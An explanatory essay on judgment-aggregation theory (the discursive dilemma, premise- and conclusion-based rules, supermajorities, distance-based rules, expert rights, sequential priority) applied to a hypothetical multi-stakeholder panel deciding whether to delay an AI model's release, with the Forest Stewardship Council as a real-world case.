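Expert panels often give estimates instead of yes-or-no answers, but their combined estimates can still contradict each other, as Dietrich and List show in their 2026 paper. In their example, three experts forecast gross domestic product (GDP), and each correctly multiplies output per worker by the number of workers. The panel's median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but its median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The average estimates of output per worker and number of workers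 imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion.

The gaps in that example are small enough to pass for rounding. They matter more when a decision hangs on a threshold. Suppose the release panel estimates a model's expected harm by multiplying the probability of serious misuse by the damage it would cause:

| | Probability of misuse | Damage if it happens | Expected harm |
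|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2% | $20 billion | $400 million |
| Government | 6% | $12 billion | $720 million |
| Civil society | 10% | $4 billion | $400 million |
| **Median** | **6%** | **$12 billion** | **$400 million** |
| **Average** | **6%** | **$12 billion** | **$507 million** |

Suppose the charter required a delay whenever expected harm exceeded $600 million. Multiplying the panel's figures for probability and damage, 6% and $12 billion, gives $720 million, so the release would be delayed. But the panel's own figure for expected harm would not exceed the threshold, whether it used medians or averages, so the release would go ahead. This is the discursive dilemma again, and only the government's delegate favours a delay.

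Under Dietrich and List's Theorem 1, no other method of combining estimates can solve the problem while meeting six conditions. Universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence carry over from the yes-or-no case. Pairwise neutrality requires that when a body splits into two camps, each united behind one set of estimates, the camp that prevails would also prevail if the camps swapped sets. Reinforcement monotonicity requires the body's estimates to stay the same if a member adopts them. Averaging violates this last condition. If half the members estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15, but it rises if a member moves from 10 to 15.

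The theorem covers every problem with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more values. A formula that calculates one estimate from two others normally creates such a set if both affect the result. Dietrich and List think independence and reinforcement monotonicity are the conditions most open to question. It is not obvious why the panel's view of expected harm should ignore what its members think about probability and damage. Dietrich and List still see a reason to want both conditions, since any rule without them sometimes lets members gain by misreporting their views.

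### No guarantee is not a prediction

None of these theorems implies that a body will contradict itself. Each proof finds a combination of answers that causes trouble and relies on universal domain, which requires the rule to handle that combination. Majority voting gives the release panel consistent answers in 58 of its 64 possible cases, and the theorem would still hold if the panel never met the other six.

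Disagreement among members need not make a panel's answers inconsistent if it follows a certain pattern. List and Pettit describe one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment, in which the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say "yes" are on one side of all those who say "no". With an odd number of members, the majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle. Suppose the civil-society delegate accepts both conditions for delay, the government's delegate accepts only *p*, and the company's delegate accepts neither. The panel then adopts the government's answers, which are consistent. No such line exists for the panel's contradictory vote. The government's delegate is the only supporter of delay, so she would have to stand at one end. But she agrees with the company on harm and with civil society on safeguards, so both would have to stand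 next to her, and only one can.

An even weaker requirement is enough to keep majorities from clashing in a body of any size that applies the charter's test. A result in List's review implies that they can clash only if some members accept both conditions, some accept only *p*, and some accept only *q*, so it is enough for any one of these groups to be missing.

Members' estimates can also follow a consistent order. If the company gave the lowest figures for both probability and damage, and civil society the highest for both, the government would be in the middle on both and on expected harm. The panel's median probability times its median damage would then equal its median expected harm, though the same might not be true of its averages.

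But a standing body becomes more likely to contradict itself at least once as it judges more models. If the chance of a contradiction is 9.4% for each model, as in the equal-likelihood case, and the judgments on each model are independent of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction over ten models is about 63%.

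## Which decision rules guarantee consistency, and what do members give up?

Some decision rules would keep the release panel's judgments consistent in all 64 cases without making one delegate a dictator, but under each of them the members lose something that majority voting gives them. *The Logical Space of Democracy* (List 2011) classifies these losses using a "democratic trilemma" between three requirements that seem reasonable for any democratic body. Except on the simplest agendas, a rule can meet at most two of them. The first two, collective rationality and robustness to pluralism (another name for universal domain), also appear in the impossibility theorems. The third, basic majoritarianism, requires that the body accept a proposition only if a majority of members accept it.

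Basic majoritarianism is less demanding than majority voting because it lets the body stay silent about a proposition that most members accept. It also does not require the body to decide question by question. But a complete body must answer all three questions, and basic majoritarianism allows only the majority's answer to each, so when the release panel's majorities clash, its answers would still contradict one another.

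To stay consistent, a body must sometimes overrule a majority or leave a question open, or else rely on its members not to disagree in certain patterns. Which of these would do the least harm depends on the body's job.

### Voting on the reasons or on the ruling

Under a premise-based rule, the panel votes on the charter's two conditions and then applies the charter to the results. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the developer must delay, although two of the three delegates oppose a delay. Members give up basic majoritarianism. Under a conclusion-based rule, the panel votes only on the delay, which loses by two votes to one, and makes no finding on either condition. Members give up completeness, and the panel's rulings come without reasons. If such a panel ordered a delay, the developer would not learn whether to make the model less dangerous or its safeguards stronger.

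List gives an example in which voting on the reasons goes badly wrong, despite the apparently strong case for it. A legislature is deciding whether to protect a natural habitat. A third of the legislators want to protect it only for scientific reasons, a third only for religious reasons and a third only for economic ones. All of them want it protected, but under a premise-based rule they would reject each reason by two to one and leave the habitat unprotected. A premise-based rule can also lead a group to accept a conclusion that every member rejects, as in the earlier case with three necessary conditions, each rejected by a different person. People who agree on what to do often disagree about why, and a conclusion-based rule lets them act on that agreement.

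A premise-based rule also needs someone to decide which questions are the premises. The release panel's charter does this, but Dietrich and List warn that in a complex system such as the economy or the climate there may be no clear way to choose. The choice can change the outcome, as the earlier example with median estimates shows. If the premises are probability and damage, the developer must delay. If they are probability and expected harm, expected harm stays at its median of $400 million and the release goes ahead. Combined with the median probability of 6%, this commits the panel to a damage estimate of about $6.7 billion, which none of its members gave.

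Delegates can manipulate a premise-based vote too. The company's delegate thinks the model could do serious harm but opposes a delay. By voting that it could not, this delegate would reverse the majority on that condition and secure the release. The civil-society delegate could do the same on safeguards. Neither delegate has a reason to lie in a conclusion-based vote, because there is only one question and an honest answer serves them best.

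According to List, if all members care mainly about the ruling, the premise-based rule produces the same ruling as the conclusion-based one, because those who want a delay have reason to accept both conditions and those who oppose it have reason to reject both. The release panel would also declare, by two votes to one on each question, that the model could not do serious harm and that its safeguards hold, although on each question two of the three members privately believe the opposite. Publishing such findings is arguably worse than giving no reasons at all.

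Under a premise-based rule, members who care more about getting the reasons right than about the ruling have no incentive to misreport their views. List suggests that public deliberation may encourage this attitude, but he admits he is speculating. Delegates to a multi-stakeholder body usually have an interest in the ruling, so a founder who chooses a premise-based rule should probably expect some tactical voting.

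### Which rule is more often right?

Whether a model could do serious harm and whether users can get past its safeguards are questions of fact, so the panel might prefer whichever rule more reliably leads to the truth. Suppose each of the three delegates has a 70% chance of judging each condition correctly, and all six judgments are independent of one another.

At least two of the three are then right about a given condition with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If both conditions hold, a premise-based panel orders the delay only if it gets both right, which has a probability of 0.784², or 61%. Under a conclusion-based rule, a delegate votes for the delay only after accepting both conditions, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. At least two of the three do so with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or 49%. The same method gives the other figures:

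| Conditions that hold | Correct ruling | Premise-based rule is right | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Delay | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | No delay | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | No delay | 95% | 98% |

The premise-based rule delays more of the models that need a delay, but also more of those that don't. If each condition is as likely to hold as not, independently of the other, the two rules are right about equally often (80.7% and 80.9%), so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. The premise-based rule is better if a missed danger is even 5% worse than a needless delay. But if dangerous models are rare, with both conditions holding for 5% of models, only one for 30% and neither for 65%, a missed danger must be about five times as bad as a needless delay for the premise-based rule to be better. The company and the civil-society organisation may well disagree about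 whether a missed danger is that much worse.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the two rules by their overall chance of being right. List, who builds on their work, objects that a single figure can mislead. A medical test that always comes back negative is nearly always right about a rare disease, but useless. He therefore looks separately at how often a rule is right when the conclusion is true and when it is false.

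The premise-based panel can also reach a correct ruling from a false finding. It has a 61% chance of judging both conditions correctly, whichever of them hold. When only one holds, its ruling is right 83% of the time, so about a quarter of those correct rulings involve at least one false finding.

The gap in accuracy between premise-based and conclusion-based rules grows with the size of the body. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number increases, or almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong. In List's example, members are 65% reliable on each of two conditions, so each has a 0.65² = 42% chance of recognising that both hold. With 51 such members, a premise-based rule would order a necessary delay about 97% of the time and a conclusion-based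 rule about 13% of the time.

The conclusion-based rule works better for other problems. List imagines the board of a space agency deciding whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Experts may be good at sensing that something is wrong but poor at locating it. Suppose one of five components is faulty, and each of three experts has a 60% chance of reporting a fault but is equally likely to blame any of the five. A vote on whether the shuttle is safe detects the problem 65% of the time. Separate votes on the components find a fault only about 20% of the time, because two experts seldom blame the same one. A panel that reviews a developer's safety case claim by claim could miss a danger in the same way if most members are worried but each doubts a different claim.

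The premise-based rule orders more delays than the conclusion-based rule when the charter requires several conditions to be met together for a delay, but fewer when any one condition is enough, so it is not always the more cautious rule.

Dietrich and List ask when a body could do without either rule and take the median view on each question, which for yes-or-no questions is the majority view. They call a member competent on a question if, whatever the true value, the member is more likely than not to avoid overestimating it and also more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. Their Theorem 4 covers members who judge independently, have the same pattern of errors and are competent on every question. As such a body grows, the chance that its median is exactly right rises toward 100%. The chance of a contradiction therefore falls toward zero, because true answers cannot contradict each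 other.

Theorem 4 is consistent with the earlier finding that large bodies of moderately reliable members are almost certain to contradict themselves when both conditions hold, because the theorem requires members to be competent on the conclusion as well as on each condition. Members who are 65% reliable on each condition do not meet this requirement, since they are more likely than not to miss the need for a delay.

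Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic". Members talk to each other and share evidence, and sometimes that evidence misleads them all. Their Theorem 5 requires only a tendency to be competent. Members' reliability may fall below 50% in some situations, as long as it is at least as likely to be above 50% by the same amount. Larger bodies still do better, but they never become infallible. Suppose the panel relies on the developer's own tests. For 80% of models the tests are informative and make each member 70% reliable, and for the other 20% they are misleading and make each member only 30% reliable. One member is then right 62% of the time and a panel of three 67%, but even an enormous panel would be right no more than 80% of the time, so independent testing would help more than extra seats.

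### Supermajorities and consensus

A body can also require more than a simple majority to accept a proposition, and take no position when neither answer to a question gets enough votes. List's threshold guarantees consistency by requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members to accept a proposition, where *k* is the number of propositions in the agenda's largest minimally inconsistent set. On the release panel's agenda, *k* is 3, so a proposition needs the support of more than two thirds of the members.

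To see why this works, suppose a body of *n* members follows the rule and still contradicts itself. It must accept every proposition in some minimally inconsistent set, which contains at most *k* propositions. More than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members accept each proposition, so fewer than *n*/*k* fail to accept it. Across the whole set, fewer than *n* members fail to accept one or more of the propositions. At least one member must therefore accept them all, which no consistent member can do.

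A threshold of exactly two thirds would be too low for the panel, because two of the three delegates accept each of the conflicting propositions. With three members, a threshold of more than two thirds requires unanimity.

A rule with this guarantee can leave the body with no position on some questions. Suppose a body of 12 members applies the same charter and needs nine votes to accept any proposition. Six members accept both conditions, three accept only the first and three accept only the second. Each condition gets nine votes, so the body accepts both. The members split six to six on the delay, so the body takes no position on it. Its judgments are consistent, but it has accepted both conditions without accepting the delay that follows from them. On Pettit's account, a rational agent should be disposed to draw that inference.

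Very few rules remain if the body must accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted. List reports that, for most standard agendas, any such rule that also treats all questions alike and respects unanimous views must be oligarchic, meaning that the body accepts exactly what every member of some fixed group accepts. If all seats are to count equally, that group must be the whole body, and the rule becomes unanimity.

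List suggests that bodies with a strongly consensual culture, such as the United Nations Security Council or the European Union's Council of Ministers, may well choose a supermajority approach. Under the strictest version, unanimity, a body whose members are each consistent and complete will never contradict itself. It will also never miss an inference, because members who all accept some premises also accept what follows from them. But it may accept few propositions. If each of 12 members has an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposition, at least nine of them will accept it 79% of the time, and all 12 only 7% of the time.

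The more necessary conditions a charter's test has, the higher the voting threshold needed to guarantee consistency. The threshold must be above two thirds for a test with two conditions, above four fifths for four, and above nine tenths for nine. Founders who add conditions to make a test more precise may therefore end up with a body that rules less often.

When the panel doesn't reach a ruling, whoever wrote the default has already decided what happens to the model. In the running example, the developer has agreed not to publish until the panel decides. With 12 members and a threshold of nine, any four could block a ruling and keep the model unpublished indefinitely without showing that it was dangerous. If the agreement instead let the developer publish after 30 days without a ruling, the same four could secure the release of a model that the other eight wanted to delay.

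### Choosing the closest consistent view

A distance-based rule looks at every consistent set of answers and chooses the one that is closest to the members' views overall. The usual measure, called the Hamming distance, counts the questions on which two sets of answers differ. Adding up the distances from all three delegates gives these totals for the release panel:

| Harm, weak safeguards, delay | Distance from government | Distance from company | Distance from civil society | Total |
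|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three sets tie, and each is one delegate's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same tie for a court of three judges. The panel would need a tie-breaker, such as drawing lots or letting the chair decide, which would in effect determine whose view becomes the panel's.

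Larger bodies tie less often. When the majority answers on this agenda are inconsistent, reversing any one of the three restores consistency, so the rule reverses the one with the narrowest majority. In the 12-member body, each condition has a majority of nine to three and the vote on the delay is tied at six each, so the rule results in a delay, which the supermajority rule left undecided. Members give up basic majoritarianism, since only half of them want a delay.

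Members also lose control over individual questions. Suppose that in a body of seven, two members accept both conditions, three accept only serious harm and two accept only weak safeguards. The votes are 5–2 for serious harm, 4–3 for weak safeguards and 5–2 against a delay. The rule reverses the narrowest result, so the body finds that the safeguards hold. Now suppose two of the members who accepted only serious harm change their minds and accept neither condition. Serious harm now loses 4–3, and the vote for weak safeguards is still 4–3. The three majorities no longer conflict, so the body finds that the safeguards are weak, even though no member changed their mind about them. This link between questions can also let members gain by misreporting their views.

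The result depends on how the rule measures distance. The encyclopedia reports an objection by Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. The government and company delegates disagree about the delay only because they disagree about safeguards, but the measure counts both disagreements. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set of answers into the other, which makes the distance between these two delegates 1 instead of 2. On this measure, the government's answers have a total distance of 2 from the panel's views, the company's and civil society's have 3 each, and rejecting everything has 4. The tie disappears and the panel orders a delay, as it would under the premise-based rule.

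Some distance-based rules are meant to spread disagreement fairly instead of minimising the total. One version picks the answers that are as close as possible to the views of the most dissatisfied member. If ten members accept both conditions and one accepts neither, a body using this rule accepts only one condition and rejects the delay, a position that none of the eleven holds.

### Members who disagree in an orderly way

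A body can keep majority voting and stay consistent if its members' views never form a pattern that produces inconsistent majorities, but it then gives up robustness to pluralism. Unidimensional alignment is enough to ensure this. It requires that members can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, supporters are on one side and opponents on the other, which still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. On the release panel, the majority answers would become consistent if any one delegate switched to any other consistent set of answers, and the three could still disagree about the model.

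Founders could look for members whose views all differ along a single scale, such as from most to least cautious, but a charter cannot keep their views on that scale. A more attractive hope is that discussion will give members' views this kind of order. Most of the evidence on this concerns rankings of options, where the equivalent pattern is called single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. When everyone's preferences fit the same line, the cycles of Condorcet's paradox cannot arise.

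In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the issues and answers again. They found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness after the discussion. An earlier version of the study reports larger shifts on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. It also reports that the shifts were not merely a by-product of people coming to agree, which fits the hope that discussion can make preferences more single-peaked even when people still disagree.

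Ingham (2013) sees "neither good theoretical reason nor solid empirical evidence" for thinking that deliberation prevents voting paradoxes. The polls are also only indirect evidence about multi-stakeholder bodies. Technical questions about AI safeguards may be obscure enough for discussion to change minds. But poll participants speak for themselves, while a delegate may have instructions from an employer and reasons not to admit a change of view. A body that adopts majority voting in the hope of orderly disagreement therefore still needs a fallback in case its majority decisions are inconsistent.

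The best-known attempt to use AI to help groups deliberate is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. The system drafts a statement of common ground, participants rate it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that these ratings do not show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the system merely found wording they could all accept. If it only found acceptable wording, the majority views of a body deciding connected questions may still contradict each other.

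Flechtner's own evidence comes from 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents and no human participants, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In 1,320 of the runs the agents deliberated for two rounds, and in the rest they only answered surveys. The study measures deliberation with an index that compares how closely each pair of participants agrees about the relevant considerations with how closely they agree about policies. The index rises when participants who agree about the considerations also agree about policies, so a group can score well while remaining divided.

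The human assemblies improved by about 0.099 on this index, while the AI groups improved by about 0.029, even with explicit instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups did best on concrete local questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on some contested ones, such as Swiss healthcare reform. They also started with about a third of the human groups' diversity of views. In a further 60 runs, the agents played characters based on real survey answers, which raised their diversity above the human level but did not improve their scores.

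The models in this study date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The study also did not test AI as an assistant to human delegates, which is the more likely use on a multi-stakeholder body. Even a large gain on the index would not guarantee consistent majorities. The release panel's three delegates already agree completely on how the charter's conditions bear on a delay, and their majorities are still inconsistent.

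## What happens when different stakeholders control different questions?

Under all these rules, every delegate has a say on every question put to a vote. Founders may prefer to divide the questions, so that technical evaluators decide how dangerous a model is and governments decide what the law requires. This can make better use of expertise, since officials may know little about testing models and evaluators may know little about statutes. It can also make decisions more legitimate. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2008) distinguishes "expert rights", which a group gives to members who know most about a question, from "liberal rights", which it gives to those whom the question particularly affects. For example, patients might claim a liberal right over whether a developer may train a model on their medical records.

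Dividing authority in either way can lead a body to contradict itself, even when all its members agree on what to do.

### A stop that nobody wants

Suppose a body consists of evaluators and government officials. The evaluators have the final say on whether a model crosses a danger threshold. The governments have the final say on whether crossing it means that the release must stop. The body also respects any view that all its members share. Within each group, everyone gives the same answers about a new model (the answers on which a group has the final say are in bold):

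| | Does the model cross the danger threshold? | If it does, must its release stop? | Must its release stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | **Yes** | No | No |
| Governments | No | **Yes** | No |
| Body | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent. The evaluators think the model is over the threshold, but they also think its developer could safely release it to vetted customers. The officials think the law requires a stop for any model over the threshold, but they don't think this model is over it. If the body defers to each group on the question it controls, it is committed to a stop that every member opposes.

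Nobody here wants the stop, whereas at least one delegate in the discursive dilemma wanted the delay. Majority voting doesn't cause the problem, because each group is unanimous. Dietrich and List's example has the same structure. Half of a climate committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical threshold, and half are experts on whether exceeding it would bring global warming. The committee accepts both claims on its experts' authority, even though every member denies that warming will happen.

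The paradox generalises a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. In Dietrich and List's version of Sen's example, Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read the book, and if he does, he wants Prude to read it too, because he would enjoy the thought of Prude being offended. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd has been exposed to. If each decides whether to read his own copy, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both want Prude to read it if Lewd does.

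Dietrich and List prove that no decision rule can always produce consistent judgments on certain agendas while meeting three conditions. Universal domain and the unanimity principle (another name for unanimity preservation) are familiar from the earlier theorems. Minimal rights requires at least two members, or two groups with no members in common, to have the final say on at least one question each. (A group needs to get its way only when its members all agree.)

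The theorem covers agendas on which every pair of questions is linked, either directly or through other questions. For instance, the evaluators' "yes" and the governments' "yes" are compatible on their own, but not once the body adds that the release need not stop. Where only some pairs are linked, the problem still arises if different parties control the two questions in a linked pair.

The proof follows the table. Suppose two answers contradict each other given some background judgments, but each answer alone is consistent with those judgments. One group accepts the first answer and the background judgments, the other group accepts the second answer and the same background judgments, and any remaining members copy either group. Each member's judgments are then consistent. But the body must accept both answers because of the groups' rights, and the background judgments because of unanimity,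 so its judgments are inconsistent.

Unlike List and Pettit's theorem, this one does not assume anonymity, systematicity or completeness. It therefore still applies to a body that no longer gives its members equal weight or votes question by question, even if that body leaves some questions open.

Giving stakeholders a veto instead of the final say doesn't help if the body has to answer every question. If the evaluators can block both a finding of danger and a finding of safety, the body can only make the finding they accept. A veto over "yes" alone constrains the body less. The release panel's unanimity rule gives every delegate this kind of veto, because it rejects any proposition without unanimous support, and it never produces a contradiction.

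### Ways out of the paradox

A body can avoid the paradox by keeping its stakeholders' remits unconnected. It might let evaluators judge models and civil society award research grants, provided nothing else on the agenda links the two. Dietrich and List compare this to people each living on their own Robinson Crusoe island, and expect such cases to be rare. They are probably even rarer on oversight bodies. Founders usually divide the questions because each party can supply part of the same ruling, and that ruling links their remits.

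Deference also prevents the contradiction, and one deferential member is enough. Suppose one official accepts the evaluators' finding on danger. She still thinks the law requires a stop for models over the threshold, so she now favours a stop, and opposition to it is no longer unanimous. In general, a deferential member agrees with each party on the questions that party controls, so the body can adopt all of that member's judgments. A member who takes no position on other parties' questions, or on anything that depends on them, can also prevent the contradiction. But Dietrich and List warn that a group can't count on having such members. Delegates from rival organisations seem especially unlikely to defer.

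If nobody defers, the body can give up the unanimity principle and order a stop that all its members oppose. Such a stop can be more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the evaluators, as a group, are right about danger 90% of the time and about the law 60% of the time, while the governments are the reverse. Assume that these judgments are independent, that both answers to each question are equally likely beforehand, and that nothing else could require a stop. Given the answers in the table, the chance that the model is over the threshold is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 85.7%. The governments have the same chance of being right about the law, so the chance that the release must stop is about 0.857 × 0.857, or 73%.

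The unanimous view is more likely to be right when members know almost as much about each other's questions as about their own. If each group were 85% reliable on the other's question, the chance that the release must stop would be only 38%. At about 79% reliability, that chance would be 50%. Dietrich and List don't try to settle in general whether experts or unanimous groups are more often right, because the answer depends on how competent the members are and how independently they judge.

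The body could instead let expert rights lapse whenever they conflict with a unanimous view, but its charter would then have to specify whose right lapses. If the evaluators lose theirs, the body declares a model under the threshold against its own experts' advice. If the governments lose theirs, the body accepts that models over the threshold may go on sale, which could affect every later case.

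### Letting specialists settle the reasons

A body willing to overrule its members' unanimous view can use what List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005) calls the distributed premise-based procedure, a version of the premise-based rule. Each subgroup specialises in one premise and decides it by majority vote. The conclusion is then derived logically from the premises, without a vote, so it can't contradict them. Members give up equal weight, because each votes on only one premise.

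Specialists may judge their own question better, but fewer people vote on it. List calculates how much better they must be to make up for this. In a body of 50 with two premises, members who are 60% reliable on both must reach about 64% on the one they specialise in. Members who start at 75% must reach 83%, or 91% in a body of 52 with four premises. The same calculation gives about 81% for members who start at 70% in a committee of nine with three premises. Trained evaluators may well have that much of an advantage over diplomats in judging whether a safeguard works, but their advantage is less obvious in judging whether criminals would bother to use the model.

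The choice of specialists can also decide the ruling. In the release panel's original split, the government's delegate thinks both conditions for a delay are met, the company's thinks only the serious-harm condition is met, and civil society's thinks only the weak-safeguards condition is met. The two conditions can be assigned to two different delegates in six ways, three of which lead to a delay. One of those three assigns harm to the company's delegate and safeguards to civil society's, even though both oppose a delay. Anyone who knows the delegates' opinions when assigning the conditions can therefore choose the outcome.

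The procedure also needs premises that settle the conclusion, and List notes that a group may have to strengthen its premises to achieve this. The rule "If the model crosses the threshold, its release must stop" does not settle whether to stop the release of a model that stays below the threshold, since there might be other grounds for a stop. To cover that case, the rule would have to read "if and only if the model crosses the threshold".

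Sometimes no one has authority to decide what follows from the stakeholders' findings. Suppose the evaluators report that the model is over the threshold, the governments report that no existing statute forbids its release, and the charter has no rule for what happens next. Whoever receives the reports then makes the decision. The whole body could instead vote on whether to stop the release, but that vote would also imply a position on what the findings require. If the body accepts that the model is over the threshold and votes against a stop, it has committed itself to the view that crossing the threshold is not enough to require one. It may not have debated that view, and the next developer will probably cite it.

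### A veto for every chamber

Some bodies give each constituency a veto over every question instead of control over a few. One example is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber and paper from responsibly managed forests. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber. According to FSC's *Governance* page, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between the Global North and South, so that no single interest can dominate.

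The rules of procedure for the FSC's latest General Assembly, in October 2025, require a motion to win a simple majority in each of the three chambers and two thirds of the vote overall (FSC, 2025). Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part, and abstentions count towards this quorum but not towards the result. With full turnout, half of one chamber can block a motion, which is a sixth of the total vote. A motion that barely passes in one chamber needs an average of about 75% in the other two.

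The chamber requirement has stopped motions with broad support. Earthsight, a campaign group critical of FSC, gives figures for the 2022 assembly in Bali in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. A motion on tracing wood through supply chains won 74% overall but failed because 54% of the economic chamber opposed it. Another motion, to require firms that advertise an FSC trading certificate to handle some certified wood, won 69% overall but failed in the same chamber. The environmental and social chambers used the same power to defeat a motion on expelling members, which 73% of the economic chamber supported.

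Chambers do not have to justify these vetoes. In the Mongabay commentary *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), the Greenpeace adviser Grant Rosoman complained that the economic chamber had voted as a bloc against other chambers' priorities without explaining why. That is one participant's opinion, but it points to a difference between a veto and an expert right. An expert right covers the questions a party knows about, whereas a chamber can block a motion on any subject.

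These vetoes don't guarantee consistency. Suppose a body with FSC's voting rule applied the release panel's charter, and each chamber were split equally among the three delegates' views. "The model could do serious harm", "users can get past its safeguards" and "the developer should not delay" would each win two thirds of every chamber and two thirds overall, so all three would pass even though they contradict each other under the charter. As before, a threshold of exactly two thirds is too low, and requiring a majority in every chamber adds nothing when every chamber is divided the same way. The chambers do prevent contradictions if each votes as a bloc, because the rule then amounts to unanimity among three consistent voters.

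FSC's assembly votes on motions one at a time, although a staff member may first explain how a motion relates to others. *FSC Governance Review 2.0* (Reinhardt 2019), an outside review that FSC commissioned, drew on more than 2,000 survey responses and over 100 interviews. Many interviewees acknowledged that the process produced motions with "ambiguity or contradicting demands", which made the staff's work very difficult. FSC's statutes forbid measures that contradict an adopted motion, so if two adopted motions conflict, staff may be unable to carry out either without breaching the other. The review doesn't count the contradictions or show that any arose from a discursive dilemma. It also found that the three-chamber system was FSC's main strength because it gave the standards credibility.

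United blocs avoid contradictions but leave many questions open. If each of the release panel's three seats were a united chamber and all three had to agree, the panel would decide whether to delay in only 28 of the 64 possible combinations of answers. It would answer all three questions in only four. This would avoid the six contradictions that majority voting produces but leave 36 cases without a ruling on delay.

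At FSC's 2017 assembly, members voted on 35 motions, and FSC reports that 20 failed. In 2025 they voted on 36, and FSC lists 16 as passed. Some of the motions that didn't pass may simply have been unpopular, so these figures don't measure the effect of the vetoes. But when a motion fails, the existing rules stay in force whether or not most members support them, and the dispute may continue. In 2025, three years after the tracing motion failed, members passed one calling for a "roadmap" for a system to track volumes of certified wood. They also passed a motion on logging in intact forests. Its proposer, Joeri Zwerts, said in Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* that the issue had stalled FSC's growth for ten years.

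FSC's *Motions Outcomes* includes a 2025 motion to add a fourth chamber, for Indigenous members, but FSC does not list it as passed. A new chamber can make a body more representative, but it adds another veto. If each chamber is united and equally likely to give any of the four consistent sets of answers, adding a fourth chamber to the release panel would raise the share of cases without a ruling on the delay from 56% to 68%.

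## How can a body stay consistent from one decision to the next?

A standing body rarely faces connected questions on the same day. The release panel might judge in March whether a model could do serious harm, in June whether users can get past its safeguards, and in September whether the developer should delay the release. By September a different official may hold the government seat, and nobody may remember exactly what the panel found in March. If the panel decides each question by majority vote, it can reach the same contradiction as before, which is easier to miss when the votes are spread over six months.

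### Letting earlier judgments bind later ones

Under the sequential priority rule, a body takes questions in the order they arrive and treats each judgment as final. If its earlier judgments imply an answer to a new question, it adopts that answer whatever the members now think. Otherwise it votes by majority. Its judgments therefore never contradict one another. The premise-based rule is a special case in which the body always decides the premises first.

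The drawback is path dependence, which means that the order of the questions can change the result. In the panel's original split, majorities accept both conditions for a delay but reject the delay itself, so the panel's judgments depend on which question comes last:

| Last question | What the panel decides by vote | What it must then conclude | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (*r*) | The model could do serious harm, and its safeguards are weak | The developer should delay | Delay |
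| Safeguards (*q*) | The model could do serious harm, and the developer should not delay | The safeguards hold | No delay |
| Harm (*p*) | The safeguards are weak, and the developer should not delay | The model could not do serious harm | No delay |

The delegates hold the same views in every row. The panel overrules its majority on whichever question comes last, and each row matches one delegate's own answers, so the order of the questions in effect determines whose view the panel adopts. When the majority views are consistent with each other, every order gives the same result.

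The order of decisions may be accidental. For example, a developer might need a ruling before the tests of its safeguards are finished, so the body would decide on the delay before it decided on the safeguards. The order may also be deliberate, since whoever sets the agenda can exploit it. Appeal courts would face a similar problem if they voted issue by issue. In *How Outcome Voting Promotes Principled Issue Identification*, Stearns (1996) credits the legal scholar John Rogers with showing that voting this way could create a considerable number of paths to a decision.

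Pettit's main objection is that the rule can make a body disregard evidence. If the body's earlier judgments together imply that a well-established truth is false, the body must reject that truth. Suppose the panel finds in March that the model could do serious harm, and decides in June against a delay. In September, independent tests show that anyone can remove the safeguards in an afternoon, and all three delegates accept the results. The panel must still find that the safeguards hold, because under the charter only that finding is consistent with its first two judgments.

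A sensible person in that position would reconsider the earlier judgments. The three judgments cannot all be right, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. The rule always keeps the oldest, although a judgment's age is a poor guide to how well supported it is. The rule also lets mistakes accumulate, because it never revises an earlier judgment. If a body gets each question right 95% of the time, independently, the chance that its first 20 judgments are all correct is about 36%.

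### Provisional votes and a record

Pettit proposes that a body treat each majority vote as a straw vote, a provisional result that members can still change. The body keeps a record of its judgments, and before it adopts a new one, someone checks it against the record.

The check has to cover the whole record, because a September vote against a delay can be consistent with each earlier finding separately and still conflict with several of them taken together. Even if no conflict involves more than three judgments, a new judgment might conflict with any of 190 pairs once 20 judgments are on record.

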